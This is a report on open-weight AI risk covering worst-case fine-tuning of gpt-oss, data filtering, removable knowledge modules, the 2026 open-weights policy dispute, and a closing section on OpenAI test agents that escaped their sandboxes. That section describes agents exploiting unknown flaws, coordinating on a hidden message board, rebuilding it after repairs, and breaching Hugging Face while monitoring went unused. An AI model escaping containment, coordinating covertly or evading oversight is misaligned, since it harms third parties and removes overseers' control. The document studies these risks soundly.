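Developers had usually tested open models by checking how often they refused harmful requests. Refusal rates are a poor measure of the danger, because people who have the weights can remove trained refusals. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI instead tested gpt-oss-120b before release by trying to make it as dangerous as possible. The researchers assumed an attacker with technical skill and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, who could train an existing model further but could not build one like it. Using OpenAI's own training tools, they made one version that almost never refused, and trained others further in biology or hacking.

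OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out two questions. The first, about absolute danger, is whether an attacker could raise the model to the "High" level in OpenAI's rules on severe risks. In biology, a High model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The second, about marginal risk, is whether the release would significantly advance the biological abilities of open models.

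The researchers compared gpt-oss with three open models (DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3) and with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had placed below High. For biology, they used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, to approximate what an attacker might get by evading its safeguards. The table shows gpt-oss's results after the extra biology training.

| Biology test | Compared with o3 | Compared with open models |
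|---|---|---|
| Practical know-how that experts rarely write down | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding mistakes in published lab procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers about the stages of a biological attack | Worse | No clear difference |
| Explaining failures in unpublished lab procedures | Worse | Clearly better |
| Four tests run with the nonprofit SecureBio, on average | About equal | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 |

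The hacking results were less worrying. OpenAI trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a program to find a hidden piece of text. Its score on professional-level puzzles rose by less than the margin of error, and o3 did at least as well on every test. In five simulated networks, no model completed an attack without hints. gpt-oss failed mostly because it misjudged how long commands would take, misused its tools and abandoned promising ideas, problems that have little to do with hacking.

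OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model had not reached High in either field. On most of the biology tests, another open model already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues accepted that the release might add a little to what open models could do in biology, but judged the added risk small.

OpenAI wanted to release the model, and its own staff ran most of the tests. However, they gave extra training only to gpt-oss and not to its open rivals, which counted against release because it probably overstated how much gpt-oss added. The tests could also have missed some of the danger, because the training data were small, the tools were simple, and most of the tests used harmless tasks as stand-ins for harmful ones. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, quotes the AI researcher David Krueger's warning that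 existing tests can reveal that a model is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe".

OpenAI's case for releasing gpt-oss depended on the model being too weak to be very dangerous, rather than on safeguards that would survive its release. That was reasonable for gpt-oss, but it doesn't show how to release a stronger model safely. A year later, GLM-5.3 could turn known flaws in real software into working attacks. Wallace and colleagues had written that even small open models might eventually reach High, and that developers would then need new methods to keep releases safe.

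### The dispute over marginal risk

The argument from marginal risk is that an attacker who can't get one model will use another that is about as good. Withholding gpt-oss would have denied it to honest users, while attackers would still have had DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2, whose weights nobody could take back. This argument is persuasive for a model that was only slightly better than its rivals.

Bengio and colleagues object that small increases in risk can add up to a large one, even if each release looks acceptable on its own, because every release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose each new open model scores four points higher than the last on a biology test, and each developer calls the difference insignificant. After ten releases, open models have gained 40 points without any developer breaking its own rule. Wallace and colleagues gave the same warning about their own method,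 and said developers should consider absolute risk as well.

OpenAI's first question set a fixed threshold, which limits how far the risk can rise as long as every developer respects it. Once somebody publishes a model above the threshold, the two tests conflict. Under the absolute test, the next developer should hold back, while the marginal test suggests that holding back would achieve little. The marginal test is then easy to abuse, because a second model can make attacks easier without scoring any higher. It may be cheaper to run, simpler to modify or less prone to making things up, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that their scores did not capture these differences.

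The answer also depends on the baseline. Zhang notes that developers need a shared baseline to make meaningful comparisons, but that establishing one is often hard. OpenAI included a closed model without refusals in its baseline because it assumed that attackers can get past a closed model's safeguards. By that reasoning, publishing an open model looks safer when companies protect their closed models poorly.

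### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A more ambitious approach is to ensure that the model never learns the dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, first published in August 2025, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) tested this by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. They used a list of key terms to find biology documents that might help someone make a weapon. Their stricter filter removed every document the list caught, about 8 to 9 per cent of the total. In a milder version, a classifier checked some of those documents and put the harmless ones back. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing needed for training.

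The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated subjects. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant biology text, over ten times as much as models with protections added only after training.

That is a big improvement, but the earlier standard was low. Casper and colleagues point out that thousands of steps of retraining may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. O'Brien and colleagues think an attacker would find it harder to assemble good training material. The test they used to measure dangerous knowledge, together with its training documents, reportedly cost more than $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material might be even harder to assemble.

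Filtering also can't stop a model from using information that somebody gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer, their filtered models answered well. Adding a defence that disrupts the model's internal activity on dangerous topics prevented this, but no defence they tried withstood retraining combined with supplied documents. A model that can search the web may therefore find much of the information its developer left out. The experiments covered only one subject, with multiple-choice questions and models much smaller than gpt-oss-120b.

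OpenAI had filtered the training data for gpt-oss too, and had roughly halved the amount of material from several biology datasets. This had no clear effect, since gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability for which OpenAI had not made that reduction. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes a more successful experiment at Anthropic. Filtering lowered the model's accuracy on a test of harmful weapons knowledge by 33 per cent, measured relative to random guessing, and preserved its useful abilities. Casper and colleagues suspect that the details of the filter matter a great deal, but developers rarely publish enough about their filters for anyone to compare them.

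Later work suggests the method can improve. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered out medical texts and, during the same training, also taught the model to be bad at predicting such texts. An attacker then needed more than 20 times as much medical text to restore the missing knowledge as with filtering alone. Their model had only a billion weights, and they tested the method on ordinary medical knowledge as a substitute for dangerous knowledge. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that filtering removes more from larger language models, at least up to 1.8 billion weights, but says it is unknown whether this holds for specialised biological models, which learn from genetic or protein sequences instead of ordinary text. The developers of one such model, Evo 2, left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals,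 plants and other complex organisms, but other researchers improved some of its risky abilities by training it on those genomes.

Filtering also takes knowledge away from honest users. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) suggests offering the public a filtered model and giving trusted users a complete one, which a developer could make by adding the missing material later. A government could use the same technique to keep models from learning about a massacre. *Position* (2026), a paper on how alignment methods can serve censors, adds that anyone who filters a public dataset also affects the models other developers train on it, perhaps without those developers knowing.

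Filtering training data is probably better suited to biology than to hacking. A model can't easily reconstruct specialised facts that it has never seen, but hacking relies on general programming skill, which developers want their models to have. Filtering the original data also would not have prevented GLM-5.3's gains in hacking, which came from later training.

### Training that resists alteration

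Other researchers leave the data alone and try to train a finished model so that later changes can't easily undo its safeguards. Casper and colleagues found that the inventors of such methods often report resistance to thousands of harmful training examples, but even the best methods fail within several hundred steps when other researchers test them. The methods that last longer tend to make the model less knowledgeable and less fluent. Casper and colleagues think these methods might work better if developers applied them for longer or during the original training, as Glarou and Jaggi have since done.

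The technology company AE Studio and Anthropic have studied a third approach, which confines dangerous knowledge to a part of the model that the developer can remove. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) calls it GRAM, for gradient-routed auxiliary modules. Ordinary training spreads what a model learns across all its weights. GRAM adds a small group of artificial neurons, called a module, to every layer for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on a text about virology, it can use its general knowledge to predict the next word, but the updates mainly change the virology module and often leave the general weights unchanged. The developer can later delete that module, which removes most of the model's knowledge of virology.

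With four sensitive subjects, one GRAM training run yields all 16 possible combinations, while filtering would require training 16 separate models. In models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights, GRAM removed knowledge about as well as filtering, and the knowledge was about as hard to restore. GRAM did better than filtering when half of the training data had no subject labels, which matters because real training data are rarely labelled well.

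A developer could publish the general weights and restrict only the dangerous modules to vetted users. According to AE Studio's *GRAM momentum edition*, a company newsletter, Dario Amodei named GRAM as a promising way to make open models safer. AE Studio has an obvious interest in reporting that, and the evidence is still thin. The largest model in the study was a small fraction of the size of gpt-oss-120b. Roland and colleagues found that removal worked better in larger models, but only relative to a complete model of the same size. In absolute terms, the larger models still contained more knowledge of the removed subject than the smaller ones, so they would help an attacker more.

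Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* adds that the researchers measured how well the models predicted text rather than what the models could help someone do. Anthropic has not used GRAM in Claude and is not sure it ever will. Some dangerous knowledge may also be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate the two.

### What remains unsolved

Casper and colleagues list 16 open technical problems. One of the most basic is that nobody can yet predict which abilities a model will develop from a given set of training data, so a model might learn something dangerous from documents that each look harmless. Researchers have tested safeguards mainly against further training, although there are other ways to alter a model. It isn't clear that anyone can make a model resistant enough to such changes to seriously hinder misuse. Copies are difficult to trace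 after release because the identifying marks that developers can put in a model often become undetectable when users modify it.

Developers also publish little about their safeguards. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded open model families released in 2025. Six reports mentioned selecting training data for safety, and only the gpt-oss report described testing the effects of tampering with the model. None mentioned tamper-resistant training, staged release or ways to trace copies. Developers may have taken precautions without reporting them, but Casper and colleagues note that private companies have little incentive to develop strong safeguards for open models. A company that does so bears the cost, while its rivals can release models without safeguards.

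### Newer releases and the framework of November 2026

One of the ten reports, for Z.ai's GLM-4.5, mentioned none of these safeguards. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 would help develop cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models in the comparison, though it seemed harder to jailbreak than other Chinese open models. Z.ai was more cautious with GLM-5.3 and delayed releasing the weights. OpenAI had released gpt-oss a year earlier, but *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that its president, Greg Brockman, responded by warning about open models whose hacking skills are at or near the state of the art.

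In November, Z.ai and the consultancy Concordia AI published rules for such releases. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, argue that a developer should treat an open model as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one, because it can't vet or monitor the users. They want developers to judge a model by what a well-resourced attacker could turn it into, and call worst-case tests like OpenAI's a necessary step before release. The results place a model in one of three zones:

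- **Green:** the risk is broadly acceptable even if people modify the model, so the developer can publish the weights.
- **Yellow:** the risk is tolerable only with precautions, such as releasing the model in stages or limiting it to approved users.
- **Red:** the model has crossed one of the red lines in an earlier framework by Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, which cover dangers such as cyberattacks and biological threats, so the developer suspends the release.

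A company that gives away some of the strongest open models has put its name to this framework, which is significant. But the framework has no fixed formula for deciding when a model is too dangerous, and Tse and colleagues expect different developers to reach different conclusions about the same model. They cite GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release but don't say which zone it was in or give any worst-case test results. The yellow zone's restrictions can also be temporary. If a staged release ends with public weights, the earlier restrictions no longer protect anyone, so the stages help only if the developer is willing to stop when it finds a problem.

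The framework leaves out loss of control because Tse and colleagues see no substantial evidence that publishing weights increases that risk. The February 2026 essay on near-future risks argued the opposite, but neither side has much evidence yet.

To address accumulating risk, Tse and colleagues ask developers to review periodically whether the combined progress of open models calls for a different threshold. A developer that decides the total risk has grown too high can withhold its next model, but it can't recall the earlier ones or stop its competitors from publishing theirs.

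## The open letter of July 2026: who should control powerful AI

In July, the release of a Chinese model started a public argument in the United States about whether governments should restrict open models and who should control powerful AI. Under the framework that Z.ai and Concordia AI published in November, a model's developer decides whether to release it.

### From Kimi K3 to the letter

On 16 July, Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which rivalled the best American models on some tests and cost less to use. It promised to publish the model's weights by 27 July. White House officials said Moonshot had built it by distilling Anthropic's most powerful model, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump administration under pressure from all sides over Chinese AI surge* (2026). China's Ministry of Commerce denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models, but argued that distillation was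 common in both countries. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question* describes this as the Chinese government's first direct response to the accusation.

Some US officials had wanted to restrict Chinese open models for at least a year. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), which relies on unnamed sources, describes several abandoned plans from 2025. The Commerce Department considered putting Chinese AI companies on the Entity List, a trade blacklist. The White House considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation stopped these plans, but some of those officials had since left. On 21 July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened Chinese developers with sanctions and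 suggested that American companies might have to disclose their use of Chinese models.

Three days later, 25 companies and organisations published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Hugging Face and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Constantin (2026) noted that day, in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were missing. Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) soon reported 32 signatories, including OpenAI, and Google joined over the weekend. By 3 August, Microsoft had listed more than 270 signatories, including Amazon and SpaceX, before closing the list, but Anthropic never signed.

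Google and OpenAI both signed while keeping their best models closed. Signing required little of them, because the letter did not commit anyone to publishing a model. Days earlier, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, Dean Ball, had written that a world dominated by open-weight models could become "a dystopian hellscape", according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*.

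### What the signatories claimed

The letter makes seven main claims:

1. Open weights let start-ups, universities and public institutions build on advanced models without training their own or paying frontier prices for every task.
2. Open weights increase competition among developers and among suppliers of chips, cloud computing and applications, which lowers prices and spreads the gains.
3. Customers who run their own copy control their data and avoid depending on a single provider.
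4. Attackers already use advanced AI, so people defending computer systems need models of comparable ability.
5. Closed models are not safe by default, because "they can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". Relying on a few of them also means that one failure can affect a great many people.
6. When more people can examine a model, they find more of its weaknesses and develop better safeguards.
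7. Distillation is a normal technique, and governments should deal with unlawful copying through targeted rules.

The signatories admitted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers can't control weights once they are published, and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They asked policymakers to avoid premature restrictions and to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power.

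The misuse of Claude and the leak of Mythos Preview are good evidence that closed models can fail, but they don't show that the same models would have done less harm if their weights had been published.

The claim about safeguards relies on an analogy with open-source software, which many people can inspect and repair. The analogy is flawed because, as Huxiu's *通篇不提中国AI的公开信* ("An open letter that never mentions Chinese AI", 2026) points out, a programmer can read source code line by line, but nobody can read billions of weights that way. Outsiders can still run useful tests on an open model that a closed service doesn't allow, but these fall short of understanding the model. Openness also doesn't guarantee that developers will build good safeguards. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports an evaluation that found GLM-5.2 only a few months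 behind leading closed models in ability but far behind in safety.

The letter does not mention China, although most of the strongest open models are Chinese. In a Council on Foreign Relations discussion of Kimi K3, one speaker said that nobody in Washington was pushing to ban open-weight models in general, and that officials were worried about Chinese models, most of which happened to be open. By that account, the signatories were arguing against a broader ban than the one under discussion. But a ban on Chinese models alone would have removed many of the best open models from the American market.

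### Amodei's reply

In a reply Anthropic published on 27 July, Dario Amodei wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about terrorists and criminals, who are unlikely to be operating as legitimate American businesses.

Amodei was more worried that an authoritarian government would build AI more powerful than America's and use it to gain permanent military superiority or repress its own people. This danger doesn't depend on whether the weights are public. Amodei suggested that the most dangerous model might be one that China trained in secret and gave only to its army and security ministry, and such a model would be completely closed.

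He proposed three measures:

- **Chip controls:** The United States should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and should crack down on smuggling. Amodei thinks that China can't build more powerful models than America without American chips.
- **Action against distillation:** Governments should deter copying on an industrial scale, which Amodei believes can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the American frontier despite their shortage of chips.
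- **Mandatory testing:** All sufficiently capable models, open and closed, should undergo tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Alignment risks are those of a model pursuing aims that nobody intended. Amodei wanted the testing to be global and thought that China might cooperate because biological weapons threaten it too.

This reply does not rely on closure alone for safety. Closed models would not need testing if keeping the weights private were enough, and the alignment tests concern dangers that exist even if every customer is honest. Amodei and the signatories also agreed on more than the public argument suggested. He accepted that open weights widen access, give customers more control and increase competition, at least for some uses, and he supported their call for targeted rules on distillation. He disputed the claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards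 easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers.

The same test could still affect open and closed developers differently. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases. If a closed model failed because of its hacking skills, its developer could add filters, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, or restrict it to approved customers. The developer of an open model has no equivalent option until somebody invents safeguards that users can't remove. Mandatory testing could therefore amount to a ban on the most capable open models, though not on weaker ones. Even an open model that passed might become dangerous after further training, as GLM-5.2 did.

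*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reported that by mid-October the US government had not imposed a general ban or put any Chinese developer on the Entity List over distillation. In November, The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* reported that the government and American AI companies were clamping down on the methods Chinese developers had long used to build their models. So far, American policy has been closer to what Amodei proposed on chips and distillation than to the ban the signatories feared.

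### Defending software

The case for giving defenders wide access is strongest in software. A company that finds a flaw in its own product can fix it before anyone exploits it, and one patch protects every customer who installs it. An open model lets the company do this work on its own machines, so it can check code that it could not send to an outside provider.

Closed services can also hinder defenders. *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), an analysis by the British law firm Mishcon de Reya, gives examples of legitimate security work that these services regularly refuse, including breaking into a client's systems with permission, reproducing known attacks and analysing live malware. Written authorisation from the client often makes no difference. Hugging Face ran into the same problem when it investigated its break-in in July.

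These examples show that defenders need capable models that will help them, but not that everyone else needs the same models. A developer can give vetted defenders a version with fewer restrictions, as Anthropic does with Mythos. Vetting gives those defenders an advantage over attackers, whereas publishing the weights gives both sides the same model at once. But the developer may leave out people who need it. CISA, for example, had to wait about two months for Mythos. Mishcon de Reya favours several levels of access with real accountability, and thinks restrictions designed for the average consumer suit security professionals badly.

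Defenders don't necessarily have the advantage when both sides have the same model. Mishcon de Reya notes that an attacker needs only one weakness, while a defender has to cover them all. Patching also deals with only part of an attack, and someone with a stolen password can get into a fully patched system. Anthropic argued in its September misuse report that AI's greater danger was in helping attackers work faster and more widely at every stage, rather than just in finding new ways to exploit flaws.

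Broad access therefore probably helps large software companies more than it helps their attackers, while small organisations that patch slowly are more likely to lose, at least for some years. In the long run, Mishcon de Reya wants engineers to treat AI as they already treat encryption, where they assume that an attacker knows the method and design the system to be secure anyway. Doing the same for AI would make secrecy less important, but many organisations would first need to replace or rebuild old systems.

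### Defending against biological attack

Biology has no equivalent of a software patch that a company can send to every user overnight. Amodei estimates that defending against a weaponised virus would take years. He bases this on Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that accelerated Covid-19 vaccines. A million honest biologists with the same model as the attacker might design a vaccine sooner, but someone would still have to test, manufacture and distribute it.

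The signatories' argument about giving defenders comparable models concerned cybersecurity and does not carry over well to biology. But the evidence about biological risk is uncertain, and *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, a 2025 guest essay in AI Frontiers, argues that governments should not restrict a general-purpose technology on uncertain evidence. It cites the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, which found AI's real-world effect on attackers' ability to develop pandemic pathogens unclear. The essay also points out that suppliers of synthetic biology services can help stop an attack, and their checks work just as well when the attacker uses an open model.

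Developers' own biology tests have since made the evidence more worrying. Waiting for better evidence before restricting open models is also risky, because nobody can undo the release of a dangerous model. A government that restricts a harmless model by mistake can lift the restriction later, though researchers and businesses will have lost something in the meantime.

This is a reason for caution about models that are strong in biology, but a much weaker reason to restrict models that are only good at programming. Frontier models usually have both skills, and the two may not be separable. Removable modules like those in GRAM might eventually let a developer publish a model with one skill but not the other.

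### Concentrated power and dependence

Even if keeping models closed prevents some attacks, it gives a few companies control over a technology that many others rely on. Three providers handle about 88 per cent of US companies' use of AI models through their software, according to the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026). Its author works for Reflection, an open-weight developer that signed the letter. A guest essay in AI Frontiers warns of "digital feudalism", in which workers, small businesses and public agencies must rent essential tools from a handful of firms.

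Governments have similar worries, especially since the US government's order in June led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 worldwide. Citing a Financial Times story, Kahn (2026) reported in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* that the British government had begun to assess how losing access to frontier models would affect the country's economy and security. The British government says it is reducing its dependence with a £1.1 billion plan for AI hardware and a £500 million fund for the country's own AI industry.

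Most countries can't spend that much. Vinicius Santana Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues for open weights on behalf of these countries in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026). He cites research that found public cloud data centres in only 39 countries, 30 of which had the specialised chips that advanced AI needs. He also cites an estimate that the United States has about three-quarters of the computing power in the world's AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent.

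An organisation in a country without such chips usually has to choose between running a small model on ordinary servers and sending its data to a foreign company. Open weights make the first option much better. Somebody else has already paid for the training, so a government can download a smaller model and adapt it to local languages and institutions. Gomes doubts that falling prices will remove the need for this, because the owner of a foreign service can change or withdraw it even if it costs almost nothing.

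Gomes also argues that restrictions can make AI use harder to supervise. If governments restrict open models without offering an alternative, he expects people to turn to smuggled chips, unofficial tools and providers outside Western regulation. He cites an American case in which a network smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips in about seven months. In a survey by the research firm Gartner, 69 per cent of 302 cybersecurity leaders suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools.

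This evidence shows that people evade controls, but it supports Gomes's prediction only indirectly. Chip smuggling reveals little about what people would do if a particular model became unavailable. The employees in the Gartner survey may have been using closed services such as ChatGPT, whose providers can monitor how they are used. Someone who runs a downloaded model privately is already unsupervised, so switching to another private model would not reduce oversight. Gomes's argument is more convincing when a ban would drive people away from a monitored service.

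Gomes still favours some government action on open models. He thinks subsidising access to monitored cloud services would keep more users where somebody can supervise them. He also wants chips with tamper-resistant parts that can verify how people use the chips. But Nvidia designs most frontier AI chips and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, so countries would still depend on a few foreign companies.

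One reply to the argument about power is that open weights strengthen authoritarian governments too. The guest essay in AI Frontiers favours openness but concedes that a closed provider can suspend unauthorised users such as China's army. A publisher of weights can't exclude anyone. Independence from a foreign provider can also be bad for a country's citizens. The surveillance system in Mali, for example, kept running on a local model after Anthropic's ban.

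Poorer countries might also come to depend on Chinese companies instead of American ones. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, wants the United States to develop safer open models so that it doesn't leave open-model development to China. A country depends less on an open-weight developer than on a closed one, because the developer can't take back a model the country has already downloaded. But the country would still need the developer to keep publishing new models.

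Another reply is that few organisations can train or run the largest models, even when the weights are free. According to Kahn, Amodei told critics in August that AI naturally concentrates economic power because it needs so much computing, and that open models only partly solve this. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*. At half a byte each, they would fill 1.4 terabytes, far more than the memory of a personal computer. Moonshot itself ran short of computing capacity and stopped accepting new subscribers three days after the launch.

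Most users of a very large open model will therefore rely on a hosting company. That still spreads power to some extent, because they can switch hosts if one raises its prices or refuses to serve them. But the companies best placed to host such models include Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which all signed the letter. In *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*, Scott (2026) objects that neither side challenges the industry's power. That criticism is stronger for the largest models than for small ones, which a hospital or a ministry can run on its own servers.

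David Sacks summed up the disagreement by saying that Amodei considers frontier AI "too powerful to distribute", while Sacks and his allies consider it "too powerful to centralize". Both could be right about the same model. If a model could help somebody start a pandemic, publishing it would be reckless, but letting one company alone decide who may use it would also be dangerous.

### Commercial motives

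Sacks accuses Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture by exaggerating AI's dangers to obtain rules that it can easily follow but that smaller rivals and open-model developers can't. Anthropic has a lot to gain from weaker competition. One investor told Axios that open models would eventually handle 95 per cent of companies' requests to AI. A source close to the administration claimed in July that every three to five months, leading AI companies or their allies proposed banning open models. The source did not name them publicly, and Amodei denies that Anthropic ever wanted such a ban.

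Amodei says Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies with low revenue or low training spending. Mishcon de Reya considers this the right structure but thinks AI companies should not set the thresholds alone. A rich company can also afford testing more easily than a small open-source team can. Kahn replies that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite strict food safety rules. Regulation can coexist with competition, but the comparison is generous because opening a restaurant costs far less than training a frontier model.

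Supporters of open models also have commercial interests. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) observes that how a company makes money helps to predict its position. Nvidia sells chips, so it benefits from every additional model people want to run. Hugging Face hosts open models, and Reflection and Mistral develop them. Many start-ups build their products on cheap open models and would have to pay more for closed ones. The number of signatories also partly reflects overlapping interests. Huxiu points out that Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator both signed, and so did a lobbying group they had set up, the American Innovators Network.

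OpenAI's and Google's signatures are harder to explain by self-interest, since cheap open models compete with their best products. The companies may simply have agreed with the letter. Signing also helped them avoid the criticism directed at Anthropic, and both publish some open models.

A company's motive doesn't determine whether its argument is sound. Amodei argues that a ban on American businesses would not stop terrorists. Anyone can check that argument without trusting Anthropic, and it would be just as good if Nvidia's Jensen Huang had made it. Likewise, the claim that defenders need capable models isn't false just because Nvidia wants to sell chips.

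Anthropic's motives matter more because its accusations of distillation depend on records of customers' activity that only it can see, so outsiders have good reason to want independent confirmation. Critics also say Anthropic is poorly placed to complain about copying because it settled a lawsuit over pirated books for $1.5 billion, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*. The settlement may make Anthropic's complaint hypocritical, but it has no bearing on whether Chinese companies copied Claude.

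Statements that go against a company's interests deserve somewhat more trust. Amodei opposed a ban that would have hurt Anthropic's cheapest competitors, although people were already accusing him of wanting one. The signatories likewise acknowledged that nobody can recall published weights.

The same caution applies to people who think the argument over open models is a distraction. In *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem* (2026), the writer danielms argues that the greatest danger comes from what frontier companies are developing internally. According to danielms, current open models are too weak to start improving themselves without human help, and smaller developers lack the computing power to use them for this. The writer discloses at the start that they work for a company that serves open models, which is a reason to check these claims carefully but not evidence against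 them.

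## The Hugging Face breach: harm caused by a developer's own models

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing internally broke into the systems of the model-hosting company Hugging Face. No spy or criminal was using them. A research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, and that only a few of its staff used, carried out most of the attack. It was about as closed as a model can be, so tighter limits on customers could not have prevented the attack.

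### How the agents got out

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack by giving AI agents tasks from ExploitGym, in which an agent has to attack a piece of software and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks before the attack, and some tasks may have no solution.

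The tests ran without the filters and instructions that restrain OpenAI's models when customers use them, because a filter that blocks hacking would have hidden what the models could do. The prototype, which was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, therefore had fewer safeguards than the products OpenAI was selling. OpenAI had also trained it to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. Some agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol joined the attack, but the prototype carried out most of it.

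The agents escaped through previously unknown flaws in an internal service that supplied them with software. They used this service to leave messages for one another and then to reach the internet. There they found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed, and combined them with unknown flaws in Hugging Face's systems.

Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from the safety group Redwood Research later examined the agents' messages and records. They counted roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board and more than 70,000 messages and files (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). About 700 of those agents took part in the attack.

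### The warnings before the attack

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet when they should not have |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 4–7 July | The agents' activity crashed the internal service; OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing |
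| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board and regained internet access |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 19–20 July | Another alert led OpenAI to its own agents, and then to their link with Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announced that its models were responsible |
| 26 August | OpenAI published its full account, and METR and Redwood published theirs |

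According to OpenAI's technical report, its monitoring detected suspicious activity on 27 June, and responders traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using a message board and moving through the network. The responders let the test continue. This may have looked reasonable because hacking was the assigned task, but the agents were attacking OpenAI's real systems rather than the software they had been given.

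OpenAI had another chance in early July, when it discovered that agents had taken administrator control of the internal service. It took the service offline, removed the agents' credentials and fixed the flaws it knew about. But the leaders handling the problem did not know that the agents had a message board, or why it mattered, although other staff had seen one weeks earlier. The repair closed one way out but did not address the agents' tendency to look for others. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the agents recreated the board two days after the repair, by a completely different method.

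OpenAI then failed to notice the attack itself for a week. On 17 July, after reading the announcement by Hugging Face, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether any OpenAI data was affected. It found out what had happened only because the agents went on to attack OpenAI's own network, which set off the alert of 19 July.

OpenAI already had software that scans a model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons as it works, for signs of misbehaviour, but had not run it on the ExploitGym tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version of the software would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Monitoring would not have spoiled the test because, unlike a filter, it does not stop a model from showing what it can do. OpenAI now requires such monitoring when it tests models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

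This remedy may become less effective. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reported that OpenAI had found that the chain of thought of its next model, Astra, could reveal substantially less about possible misbehaviour.

### What the agents took, and what they wanted

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and gained complete control of at least one. They obtained some internal data and credentials for its systems, and downloaded four private code repositories. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's later finding that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, apparently connected with hacking tests. Hugging Face found no tampering with the models it offers the public.

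Other organisations suffered smaller intrusions. The agents took over an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, and used it as a base for the attack. They also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on other services. Inside OpenAI, they gained administrator access to a research cluster and could read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI said none of this affected its customers' data.

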